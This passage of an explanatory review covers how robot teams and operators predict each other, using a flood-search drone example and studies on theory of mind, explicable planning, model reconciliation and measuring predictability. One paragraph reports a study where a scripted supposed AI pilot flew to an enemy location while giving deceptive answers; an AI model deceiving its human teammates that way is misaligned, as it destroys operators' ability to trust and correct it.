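For the last step, the researchers compared two methods. One answered each question by applying hand-written rules to logical predicates, which are statements the software treats as true, such as "the plate is on the counter". The other gave the second record to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and asked it to choose the person's answer.

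The researchers kept data from 30 of the 42 people they recruited. When the robot could see the whole kitchen, the rules scored between 55% and 75% on average, with half a point for near misses on location questions. GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a restricted view, the two methods did about equally well. Restricting the robot's view did not significantly change the rules' score, although the robot always knew where its partner and the cooking equipment were.

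The predictions matched people's answers about as often as the correct answers did, so a program that assumed everyone knew everything would have scored about the same. Kolb and Feigh infer that people soon saw the changes that mattered but did not always remember them. A drone's software could also fail to account for forgetting if it assumed that an operator knows everything that has appeared on the screen.

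GPT-4 worked from a record of what each person could have seen, which did not show what they had overlooked or forgotten. Current language models are far more capable and might answer such questions better, but they would also need evidence of these lapses, for example from the person's recent actions.

### How the operator wants the task done

Two operators can have the same goal and beliefs and still want different things from a drone. One may want drone 2 to inspect the bridge as fast as possible, while another would accept a slower flight that leaves more battery. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, found that most earlier systems estimated what a person was trying to do, and few estimated how the person wanted it done. The Operationalized Intent framework represents the "how" with two lists:

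- Quality goals are preferences that the machines can trade off against each other, such as staying within the normal operating range. The software ranks them by their current importance to the operator.
- Execution constraints are limits, such as a minimum safe altitude. Each is marked as normal, enforced (currently limiting what the machine does) or overridden by the operator. A pilot has to override the altitude limit to land, for example.

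Designers and operators agree on the lists beforehand, and only the ranking and the markings change during the mission. In the flood search, the operator might rank "finish before the water rises" above "keep a large battery reserve", then reverse them when the wind picks up. A drone that has lost its link could use the latest ranking to choose the plan the operator would probably have approved.

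Schneider tested the ranking with seven operators of a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Each flew three missions and repeatedly ranked nine quality goals, which have 362,880 possible orders. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned to estimate the rankings from data such as fuel level and distance to restricted airspace. Schneider tested the model on five missions that were not in the training data.

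For comparison, Schneider measured how much the operators disagreed with one another in each situation. If the estimates were only as close to an operator's ranking as other operators' rankings were, about 50% would fall within the range covered by the middle half of these disagreements, 25% would be closer and 25% further away. The best version did better, with 43% within the range, 41% closer and 16% further away. But this version was also given each operator's identity and top-ranked goal, so the operator had supplied part of the answer. The five versions did not differ significantly when Schneider compared only the estimates made at the moments operators gave their rankings.

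The estimates were worst for two operators whose priorities differed from everyone else's. The estimates also failed to adjust at first when one operator lost the link to the aircraft, because the data did not include the link's state. In another mission, the data fully recorded a generator failure, but the software did not detect the change in priorities that followed. More data would have helped with the lost link, but the generator failure required a better way of learning what the data meant.

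### Predicting people in simulated search and rescue

The largest tests of these ideas came from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams*, machines' inability to understand people was holding back human-machine teams. Arizona State University and the company Aptima worked on the programme, which used the video game Minecraft (ASU News, *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, 2024). Other groups built the AI agents, including a group at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) that aimed to infer players' goals, strategies, beliefs, mental workload and future actions in real time.

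The programme's second study, *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021), tested such inferences directly. In it, 64 teams of three people searched a virtual building for victims. Each player's map was missing different parts. Players could leave numbered blocks as signals, but the researchers gave one member of each team a different key. A block marked "1" meant "no victim here" to two players and "regular victim here" to the third, so a player could walk past a victim because of a false belief about what a teammate's signal meant.

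Six AI agents and up to three human observers followed 24 missions that the researchers had kept out of the agents' training data. They made four kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | Accuracy expected from guessing |
|---|---|
| The team's final score | Not applicable |
| Which map each player had | 17% |
| Which key each player had | 33% |
| Whether the player with the different key would enter a marked room | 50% |

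The agents beat guessing in nearly all cases, but the human observers did better than every agent on all four judgements. The agents were furthest behind on the two that involved false beliefs. Their methods ranged from neural networks to Bayesian inference over models of the players, and no agent was consistently the best. The comparison with humans is rough because there were few observers and they had different information. They watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents used data recorded by the game.

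During a mission, the agents got better at identifying keys but not maps, possibly because players often ignored their maps. Watching someone reveals little about knowledge that doesn't affect what they do. For the same reason, a drone's software can't infer from an operator's orders whether the operator has read a report that wouldn't change those orders. This may not matter until the report becomes relevant.

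Later studies tested agents as advisers. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that each team in the third study had three people and at most one AI adviser. When one operator has four drones, the situation is nearly reversed, because several machines must understand one person. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling* (2023) describes a Bayesian network that estimated how a person was making decisions in simulated search and rescue, so that software could choose what advice to give and when.

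*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the ASIST studies with AI helpers because an agent could do the task, perhaps even optimally, without theory of mind. For example, an adviser that always reminds players to check every room may help the team without modelling what they know. The criticism applies less to the second study, which included direct questions about false beliefs, but even there an agent could have predicted some room entries from players' habits.

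Interactive tests of language models need to rule out the same shortcuts. A demanding test would let a model follow a mission, give the operator and the robots different information, and score the model's predictions of the operator's next order. The model should beat both a program that assumes the operator knows everything the robots know and one that always predicts the operator's most common order. Kolb and Feigh's results suggest that the first program would be hard to beat in a task where people see most of the relevant information.

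### Several explanations for one action

Baker and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits an unlimited number of goals. Giving complicated explanations a lower prior helps, but Bayes' rule can't assign a probability to an explanation that the designer left out. In the bridge example, an operator who knows about the closure might send a truck to the bridge to put up barriers. Software that detects only that the truck is heading for the bridge should allow for this. Raising the probability that an operator who knows would give the order from 0.05 to 0.3 would change the final probability that the operator knows from 0.08 to 0.33.

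Operators also change their minds. In a second maze experiment, people saw a whole route and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The model with changing goals correlated at 0.95 with their answers, compared with 0.57 for the model with one fixed goal. A drone's software therefore has to give old orders less weight than recent ones. If it discounts old orders too quickly, a single odd order will outweigh an hour of consistent behaviour, but if it discounts them too slowly, it will keep predicting a plan the operator has abandoned.

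### Conversations the robots can't hear

A robot's model of a person can only be as good as its information about what that person has seen and heard. When a participant in Kolb and Feigh's study put down a plate outside the robot's view, the robot's record still showed the person holding it. The software copied this mistake into its estimate of the person's beliefs, although the person knew where the plate was.

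Operators talk to people by phone and across the room, so the drones will often miss something. Suppose an engineer has just phoned to tell the operator that the bridge is open again. The software should allow for this before it concludes that the operator missed the report. If it starts with a 10% chance of such a call and divides the rest equally between an operator who knows of the closure and one who doesn't, the three possibilities compare as follows:

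| Possibility | Before the order | Chance of sending the truck | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed, operator knows | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Bridge closed, operator doesn't know | 45% | 60% | 71% |
| Bridge open again, operator has heard | 10% | 90% | 24% |

There is now almost a one in four chance that the operator is right and the drones' map is out of date. In the hidden food cart experiment, people likewise used someone's movements to infer what only that person could see.

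### Privacy

Recording phone calls would fill some of these gaps, but it would also give the software, and possibly the operator's employer, access to private conversations. Estimates of attention and workload raise a similar problem because they may depend on eye movements, tone of voice or response times. Freeman and colleagues recorded players' speech and video and used 469 survey items, including some about personality. The players volunteered and signed consent forms, whereas an operator may have to accept monitoring to keep a job.

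Schneider's best version used operators' identities, which suggests that personal data can make the model more accurate. But if the software records that an operator probably missed a warning at 15:12, that estimate could later be used as evidence in a disciplinary hearing, even if it was wrong. Operators who fear this may open every alert just to look attentive, and the software would then overestimate what they know.

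Designers can reduce the risk by collecting only what the robots need for the current mission and deleting it afterwards. To estimate whether the operator knows about the bridge, the software needs to record whether the report was open on the screen, but not the operator's heart rate. Schneider also recommends that operators be able to see and correct the software's estimate of their intent. If the software wrongly shows "probably hasn't read the bridge report", the operator can correct it with one click, which also gives the drones better evidence than they could get by watching the operator.

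## Closing the gap between what the operator expects and what the robots plan

Drone 3 has finished Mill Street and has to fly to the school. The operator expects it to cross the park, but it turns away and follows the river. A rescue helicopter is about to land in the park, so the authorities have declared a no-fly zone there. The drones have received the notice, but the operator hasn't seen it.

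The drones plan with a model of the task that includes the map, the goals and the cost of each action. The operator predicts their actions with a different model, which consists of the operator's beliefs about the drones and their task. As *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out, even a robot's best plan may make no sense to a person whose idea of the robot's model is wrong.

The drones' software can look for such cases by running its planner twice, once with its own model and once with its estimate of the operator's. If the two plans differ, the operator is likely to be surprised. The drones can then change their plan, change the operator's expectation, or do some of both. The check depends on an accurate estimate, though. If the software wrongly assumes that the operator has read the notice about the park, both models produce the river route and the software gives no warning.

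### Explicable planning

Explicability is how closely a robot's plan matches what the observer expects of it. To balance it against efficiency, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed that a robot should choose the plan that minimises

cost of the plan + *α* × distance from the expected plan

The number *α* sets how much extra cost the robot accepts to avoid one unit of difference. Suppose drone 3 has more streets to search, and wind makes some orders quicker than the operator would expect. If distance is the number of unexpected moves, three possible plans compare as follows:

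| Plan | Minutes | Unexpected moves | Total if *α* = 0.2 | Total if *α* = 1 | Total if *α* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest order | 20 | 3 | 20.6 | 23 | 32 |
| Compromise | 21 | 1 | 21.2 | 22 | 25 |
| Expected order | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The drone picks the quickest order when *α* is 0.2, the compromise when it is 1, and the expected order when it is 4. No value of *α* would help with the park, because the drone can't legally fly the expected route.

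The formula requires the expected plan, which nobody can observe. Zhang and colleagues got around this by having people watch plans one action at a time and label each action with the task it seemed to serve, leaving the label blank if the action seemed to have no purpose. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label, so a ten-action plan with two blanks scores 0.8. They then trained a statistical model on these examples to predict the labels for new plans.

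The researchers tested the method with a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks that looked alike. Heavy blocks took more effort to lift, so the robot's least-effort plan sometimes included extra moves to avoid lifting one. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot and labelled its actions. They saw a purpose in 97% of the actions in the explicable plans, which they rated 9.65 out of 10 for how understandable they were, and in 78% of the actions in the least-effort plans, which they rated 6.92. The researchers had picked towers for which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the average benefit in ordinary use would be smaller.

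In a separate simulation, a planner that favoured predictable plans needed only 0.4% to 12% more steps than an ordinary one. The simulation used rules in place of human observers.

An explicable plan also doesn't correct the operator's mistaken belief. People who watched the robot lift a heavy block, as they expected it to, had no way to learn that the block was heavy, and would be just as puzzled the next time the robot avoided one.

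### Expectations that change during the plan

People revise their expectations as they watch a robot act. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a robot that fetches four valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route and doesn't know that it is sensitive to heat. When the robot avoids a long corridor near the fire, the supervisor may guess why. After that, another detour around the fire would make sense to the supervisor, and a shortcut past the flames would be confusing, even if it were the robot's most efficient option.

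Active explicable planning takes these changes into account. It chooses the plan with the highest value of

average probability of each action, given what the observer believes at that moment − *γ* × cost

where *γ* is the weight on cost. Suppose the operator gives a 20% probability to the idea that drones avoid wind. Drones that avoid wind would take a sheltered detour with probability 0.9, and other drones would do so with probability 0.1. Before the first detour, the operator therefore expects it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Seeing it raises the operator's belief that drones avoid wind to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, and the probability of a second detour to 65%. A planner that assumed fixed expectations would treat the second detour as no less surprising than the first, and might send the drone through the wind to avoid it.

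Hanni and Zhang tested the idea on 60 people recruited online, who watched a taxi's schedule unfold one passenger at a time. Passengers further away paid double. They told participants it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. Three groups of 20 each saw a different schedule.

| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score from the model | What participants concluded about traffic |
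|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 5.2 | 0.123 | No clear conclusion |
| Explicable | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light, which was wrong |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy, which was right |

The ordinary explicable schedule did what people expected in light traffic, so it lost money and confirmed their mistaken expectation. The active schedule corrected that expectation while earning about a fifth less than the highest-paying schedule. Participants also reported a significantly lower workload with the active schedule than with the highest-paying one, but the reduction relative to the explicable schedule was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

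The experiment is good evidence that people learn about a machine's circumstances from its choices. It is weaker evidence that the active schedule was easy to predict, because the explicability scores came from the planner's own model and the researchers never asked participants which passenger would be next. They did ask about traffic after every step, which may have made participants think about it more than they otherwise would.

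The method also assumes that the observer sees every action, but the operator learns nothing from drone 3's detours while the drone is out of radio contact.

### Telling the operator the missing fact

The robot can also keep its best plan and correct the operator's model. In model reconciliation, the robot tells a person the facts that make its plan sensible in that person's own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, search for the smallest such set of facts:

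1. The software lists the differences between its own model and its estimate of the person's model.
2. It corrects one difference in the person's model and finds the cheapest plan there.
3. If the robot's actual plan is now as cheap as any other, the software reports that correction and stops.
4. Otherwise it tries the other single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets.

In the flood search, the operator doesn't know about the no-fly zone. Suppose the operator also doesn't know that wind is slowing the drones along the river, or that a crane is blocking their way over the market.

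| Route to the school | Operator's model | Operator's model plus the no-fly zone | Drones' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the park | 4 minutes | Closed | Closed |
| Along the river | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Over the market | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | Crane in the way |

With only the wind or only the crane added, the park would still be the best route. Adding the no-fly zone makes the river the best route, so the search stops and the software shows the operator the message "The park is closed to drones."

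That explanation is complete for now, but it may not hold up once the operator learns more. If the operator later hears about the wind, the river will appear to take nine minutes and the market seven, so the drone will seem to have chosen the slower route. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever other differences the person later discovers. Here it would include both the no-fly zone and the crane, which together leave the river as the only route.

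Neither explanation is enough for the operator to predict when the drone will arrive. An operator who knows about the no-fly zone and the crane but not the wind will still expect the drone three minutes too early. The search only makes the drone's plan look like the best choice, so a designer who wants the operator to predict accurately should also report any fact that would change the prediction.

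In tests on two standard types of planning problem with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations contained one to three facts and the longer-lasting ones one to five. In a third type, with five differences, the robot had to reveal four or five. The search can be slow because each extra difference doubles the number of possible sets of facts. In one set of four problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. Computers are faster now, but an operator in an emergency would still need the software to check the most likely facts first.

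Several sets of facts may be equally small. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The method also assumes the person can find the optimal plan as reliably as the planner can. An operator who knows the park is closed could still overlook the river route.

### What people did with the explanations

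Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method in a mock search and rescue. In their first study, 22 people took the robot's role and explained its route by correcting a teammate's out-of-date map. When participants could write as much as they liked, they mostly listed every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave the same kind of minimal explanation as the algorithm. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added written comparisons with other routes.

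In the second study, 27 people acted as the commander. They saw a route on a map that might contain errors and had to decide whether it was the robot's best route or just one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation were usually right. This shows that people can use map corrections to judge a plan, but the study did not test whether they could predict what the robot would do next. Map corrections are also probably easier to understand than corrections to a robot's rules.

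The robot used three kinds of plan, whose average costs show what it gives up by explaining less:

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the participant's model | 0 | 16 |

A robot can choose among these options by adding a penalty for each fact the person has to absorb. If these averages described a single task, the robot should take its own best route and explain it when the penalty is below 2 units per fact, take the expected route when it is above 7.5, and choose the compromise in between. In the flood search, the penalty might be low while the operator is waiting and high during three simultaneous alerts.

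Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot took the route that was best on their own map. Some asked far more often than others, so a team could also adjust the penalty for each operator.

### When to volunteer information

People in good human teams often pass on information before anyone asks for it, which researchers call anticipatory pushing. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied this behavior in 30 teams that flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. Each team had a human navigator and a human photographer, who both believed their pilot was an AI. The pilot was actually a researcher following a script.

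People volunteered more information in missions with equipment and pilot failures than in the routine mission, and the navigator sent the most to the pilot. Volunteering more information was associated with higher trust between the two humans, but not with trust in the pilot.

The script did not let the pilot volunteer information, so the experiment can't show whether people benefit when a machine does. It also can't show why trust in the pilot fell during the difficult missions. The pilot's silence may have contributed, but in one of the failures the aircraft flew to an enemy location while the pilot gave deceptive answers, which would be enough to lower trust. The difficult missions also always came after the routine one, so practice may explain some of the extra pushing of information between people.

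A robot needs a rule for when to speak up. Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, developed one for drones that recommend routes to a person. The drones explain a change of route only if the value of the explanation exceeds the cost of interrupting:

value = the largest of *αD*, *βT* and *γD* + *κT*

Here *D* is the difference between the results the drones expect and those the person expects, *T* is the difference between their routes, and the Greek letters are weights. For each map square that lies on only one of the routes, the software adds to *T* a discount, such as 0.8, raised to the power of the square's distance from the person, so differences near the person count most.

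Suppose the drones change the route they recommend for the rescue boat. The expected results are the same, so *D* is zero, *β* and *κ* are 1, and the interruption cost is 3. The routes differ by two squares at each of three successive distances. If the difference starts one square ahead of the boat, *T* is 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) = 3.9, so the software explains the change. If it starts four squares ahead, *T* is 2.0, so the software would wait until the boat was two squares from the fork, when *T* reaches 3.1. That might be too late for a boat that needs time to turn, so a designer would have to choose the discount to suit the vehicle.

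Luebbers showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction three recordings of a treasure hunt with drone assistants. The students rated the usefulness of the drones' explanations on a five-point scale. Explanations timed by the rule averaged 4.16, compared with 2.74 for explanations every four turns and 2.34 for explanations every turn. The rule produced five explanations, as many as the four-turn schedule, so its advantage came from better timing rather than fewer interruptions. The students only watched, so their ratings don't show whether the timing would have improved their decisions.

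The content of an explanation also affects how people respond to it. Luebbers analysed data from 91 people who played the game themselves. Players found explanations most trustworthy and helpful when they described the surroundings, such as the chance of treasure at each location. But they followed the drones' advice most often when the explanation stated the expected result, such as how many moves it would take to find the next treasure. A designer who measured success by compliance would choose the second kind, even though it gives operators less information for checking the advice.

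### When each side models the other

Klein and colleagues asked for teammates who can predict each other, and a more direct test of this idea needs a machine with a model of its partner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, paired people with a language-model agent in a game where the two cooked burgers in a shared kitchen. In one version of the agent, the model regularly wrote a summary of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and adjusted its behaviour to fit. The other version made no such summary. The researchers analysed data from 68 people, each of whom played three rounds with both versions. Their best scores were as follows:

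| Who could send messages | Without a model of the person | With a model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Giving the agent a model of the person made no significant difference to the score. With the model, people felt that the agent understood them slightly better and that they understood it slightly better. When asked what made them feel understood, they mostly mentioned that the agent did different jobs from theirs and fitted in with what they were doing.

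Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages. People found it hard to write or read messages while cooking, and most averaged fewer than one per game. They learned more from watching the agent move, which an operator can do only when the robot is in view.

The agent's model may not have been very useful. In an earlier check with a software partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the model and 115.5 without it, but ten games per version were too few to rule out chance. The language model, GPT-4o mini, is also far behind current ones. More fundamentally, both players could see the whole kitchen, so the agent had little hidden knowledge to infer. In the flood search, the operator and the drones see different things, so an accurate model could be more useful.

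*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) supports this explanation with a pilot study in which a robot worked with people without knowing their goals. The team needed 5.2 steps on average when the software inferred the person's goal, 6.4 when it used a language model without this inference, and 10.2 with a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Although the study was small, the results suggest that modelling a partner helps when the partner knows something the robot doesn't.

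*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) draws a different lesson from the burger experiment, arguing that what mattered was people's understanding of the agent. This goes further than the results do, since their understanding improved very little and scores did not rise with it. The paper also argues that researchers should study how people and machines adapt to each other instead of giving machines isolated theory-of-mind tests. This point is sound, because an agent could pass such a test and still be a poor teammate. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also emphasizes people's understanding, arguing that those who work with language models need an accurate idea of what the AI knows and doesn't know.

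### When both sides adapt at once

Two good predictors can still get in each other's way. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side, each has reacted sensibly to a car that was expected to go straight on. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this problem with pairs of language-model agents that reasoned at three levels:

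- A level-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning.
- A level-1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0.
- A level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1.

In one task, the agents scored only when they picked different options. In another, they had to pass each other in a small maze, and in a third they cooked together.

| Pair of agents | Points for picking differently, out of 75 | Steps through the maze, limit 30 | Time to cook, limit 100 |
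|---|---|---|---|
| One level apart | 75 | About 6 | 44–51 |
| Same level or two levels apart | 0 | 23–30 | 84–100 |

Deeper reasoning did not always help. A level-2 agent did well with a level-1 partner but badly with a level-0 one, because it wrongly expected the level-0 partner to anticipate its moves.

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts the partner's next action at each of the three levels, and multiplies a level's weight by about 0.37 whenever that level's prediction is wrong. If only the level 1 predictions are right in the first two rounds, level 1 has 79% of the total weight, and the agent will usually rely on it in the third. They report that this agent coordinated well with different kinds of partner. But no people took part, and a person may change their way of reasoning just as the agent settles on an estimate.

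In the flood search, the operator might steer drone 1 by hand while drone 3 chooses its own street. Both drones start on Quay Street, with East Street still unsearched. The operator and drone 3 each see the overlap and switch to East Street, where the drones meet again, and both then go back. They can keep switching like this for as long as each reacts to the other's last move.

It helps if they don't always react. If the operator switches with probability *a* and drone 3 with probability *b*, the chance that they end up on different streets is

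*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

This is zero if both always switch, 50% if each switches half the time, and 80% if the operator always switches and the drone switches one time in five. With a commitment, such as "Drone 3 will stay on Quay Street until 15:40", *b* is zero, so the operator can move to East Street and be certain that the drone won't follow.

Slower adaptation also helps when the two sides are adjusting a quantity. Suppose drone 3 flies back into radio range every ten minutes, and the operator looks for its report every four. If each adopts the other's interval, the drone returns every four minutes and the operator checks every ten, so they have just swapped. In general,

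new gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old gap

where *a* and *b* are now the fractions of the gap that each side tries to close. If both fractions are 1, the gap changes sign each time but never shrinks. If both are 0.25, it halves with each adjustment, from six minutes to three and then to one and a half. If one side stays put and the other adapts fully, it closes at once.

Neither calculation accounts for the fact that a person would probably notice the pattern and break it. The calculations still support Klein and colleagues' suggestion that machines should have explicit limits on their behaviour, and they add a reason for it: the operator can adapt to a drone more easily if the drone isn't adapting at the same time.

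A drone that adapts slowly will also be slow to respond when the operator really has changed the plan. A commitment can be worse if a heat signal appears on another street, so Drone 3 should state what would cancel its commitment as well as when the commitment ends. The end time is especially useful if the radio fails, because the operator then knows how long to rely on the commitment without hearing from the drone again.

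## Specifying and testing predictability

To build and test a predictable robot team, designers have to decide who needs to predict what, how far ahead and how accurately. "The operator should not be surprised" is a sensible aim, but it is not specific enough on its own to build or test a system from.

### One row of an interdependence table

Johnson and colleagues begin with the work itself. In their interdependence analysis, designers break a task into small steps and list the abilities each step requires. They then consider different ways to share each step, with one team member performing it and others supporting, and give each member a colour:

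| Colour | Meaning for the performer | Meaning for a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute, but not do it alone | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose the step is to judge whether a heat signal on another street is a person. In the flood search, this row of the table has two alternatives, shown here one above the other:

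| Alternative | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 3 decides | Drone 3 is yellow because it sometimes mistakes a warm chimney for a person | The operator is yellow because a person would usually recognise the chimney |
| The operator decides | The operator is orange because the street is out of sight | Drone 3 is orange because it has to send the image |

If the designers want to support both alternatives, each side needs to see, predict and direct certain things:

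| | Operator | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| See | The image, the houses still unsearched and the age of the last report | Whether the link is up and whether the operator has opened the image |
| Predict | The drone will ask before it leaves the street, but will go without asking if the link is down | The operator usually answers within 30 seconds |
| Direct | Approve, refuse or postpone the diversion | Ask for a decision and warn that the street is unfinished |

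The link was down when drone 3 left Mill Street at 15:12, so the operator could not see the image or refuse the diversion. The operator's only remaining protection was knowing in advance what the drone would do without a link.

Meeting one requirement can create others. The operator can help only if drone 4 relays the image, so the table needs another row for keeping the relay in place. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a blind person who gets a guide dog to help with navigation and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

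### What a competition win can show

Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose, with communications delayed by at least half a second. Their team came first of the 26 that qualified, scoring 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39.

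The result shows that a system designed this way can work well on hard tasks, but not how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in their walking software, staff and much else, and no team built the same system without the method. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The challenge involved only one robot, so it did not test whether the table stays manageable for a team of robots. A direct test would give several design teams the same brief, randomly assign half of them to use the method, and have other people operate the resulting systems.

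During the preparation, the team recorded a script that made the robot grasp and lift the hose, but it failed repeatedly. The table indicated that it failed because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and automatic playback had removed the operator's chance to check it. The team then played the script one step at a time and showed the operator each action in advance. Predicting the robot's actions still wasn't enough, because an operator who foresaw a mistake could only abort and record a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

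In the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. The earlier versions were not part of a controlled comparison, but the team's experience suggests that designers should specify both how the operator makes a prediction and what the operator can do about it.

### Requirements that someone can test

The MITRE guide by McDermott and colleagues lists general requirements drawn from research. A machine should communicate its goals, abilities and limitations so that people can predict its actions. It should behave as the operator expects "under all circumstances", and it should understand and predict the actions of its human teammates. For example, a drone's software could infer that an operator who puts their hands on the controls is about to take over.

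The guide has two sets of requirements for what-if exploration. One covers comparing the consequences of different solutions, and the other covers directing the machine's work, including changing its default assumptions. An operator who knows that the river is rising faster than the rate assumed in the planner needs to be able to correct that rate and compare the consequences of different solutions.

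These requirements are deliberately general, and McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to adapt them. A design team for the flood search might write:

| General requirement | Version for the flood search |
|---|---|
| Behave as the operator expects | In link-loss tests, at least 90% of trained operators shall correctly name drone 3's next action |
| Communicate limitations | The display shall list every event that can make a drone leave its street without permission |
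| Predict human teammates | The software shall predict the operator's next order better than a program that always picks the most common order |
| Support what-if exploration | The operator shall be able to change one drone's task or the expected water level and see the effect on the whole team within 20 seconds |

Designers are responsible for setting the numbers. A 90% target may be too low if a wrong guess could leave someone stranded, and 20 seconds may be too slow for an operator with three alerts. According to the guide, its requirements can also contradict each other, because no single system needs them all. For example, one requirement is that a machine should be able to adjust its behaviour to different operators, which could make the machine harder to predict after a shift change.

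### How far ahead operators need to predict

McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. The interviewer first describes the planned system, since the experts may never have used anything like it. Among other questions, the interviewer asks what they most need to understand about what might happen next, and then follows up with, "Are you predicting the next few minutes, or is it hours, days, weeks?" If an answer is vague, the interviewer asks for a real example.

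The designers then sort the answers by theme and turn them into short statements of who wants what and why. In the flood search, a boat dispatcher might explain that it takes two minutes to decide to send the boat and eight minutes for it to cross the river. The designers could then write, "As a boat dispatcher, I want to know which streets will still be unsearched in ten minutes, so that I don't send the boat to the wrong one." The officer who decides when to stop for the night may need a forecast of several hours. Both would need forecasts of the drones' battery life, but only the dispatcher would need them to be accurate to the minute.

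People don't always know what they predict, especially when they do it by habit. The designers should compare operators' answers with recordings of past missions to see how long before an event the operators actually began to prepare for it.

The guide also includes an interview for reviewing a finished system. In a trial with a later version of IMPACT, the military planning software for several vehicles, the interview uncovered some specific surprises. Plans that the software started by itself appeared on the screen without explanation, and users had to find out why. Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until the operator noticed. Interviews like this can find problems with little effort, but they don't measure how often the problems occur.

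### Five measures

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easy, but they may not know what they have missed. Designers can measure predictability more objectively in at least five ways:

| Measure | What it interrupts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the screen frozen | The whole mission | Information that operators look up instead of remembering |
| Questions during operation | The operator's attention | Gaps that the question itself prompts the operator to fill |
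| Predicting the next action | The mission or the operator's attention | Whether the operator would have made or used the prediction unprompted |
| Time to notice a deviation | Nothing | Whether the operator saw it coming |
| Mission performance | Nothing | Mistakes that luck or a teammate made harmless |

The best-known frozen-screen method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) points out that this method may test memory instead of awareness, and that it is hard to use outside a simulator. To test predictability, the questions must be about the future, such as where drone 3 will be in two minutes,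 unlike the questions in the first squad-robot experiment.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks questions and times the answers while the operator keeps working. A slow, correct answer may mean that the operator had to search for the information. The method works in the field, but as Nguyen and colleagues note, the questions can direct people to the information they need. For example, an operator who has just been asked "Is Mill Street finished?" is less likely to send the boat away by mistake. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied whether recording brain activity could avoid such interruptions.

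A prediction task tests more directly whether the operator's mental model works. The researcher describes or shows a situation and asks the operator what the robot will do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists such tasks among several ways to measure how well people understand AI systems, but warns that researchers still need to establish how reliable and valid these methods are.

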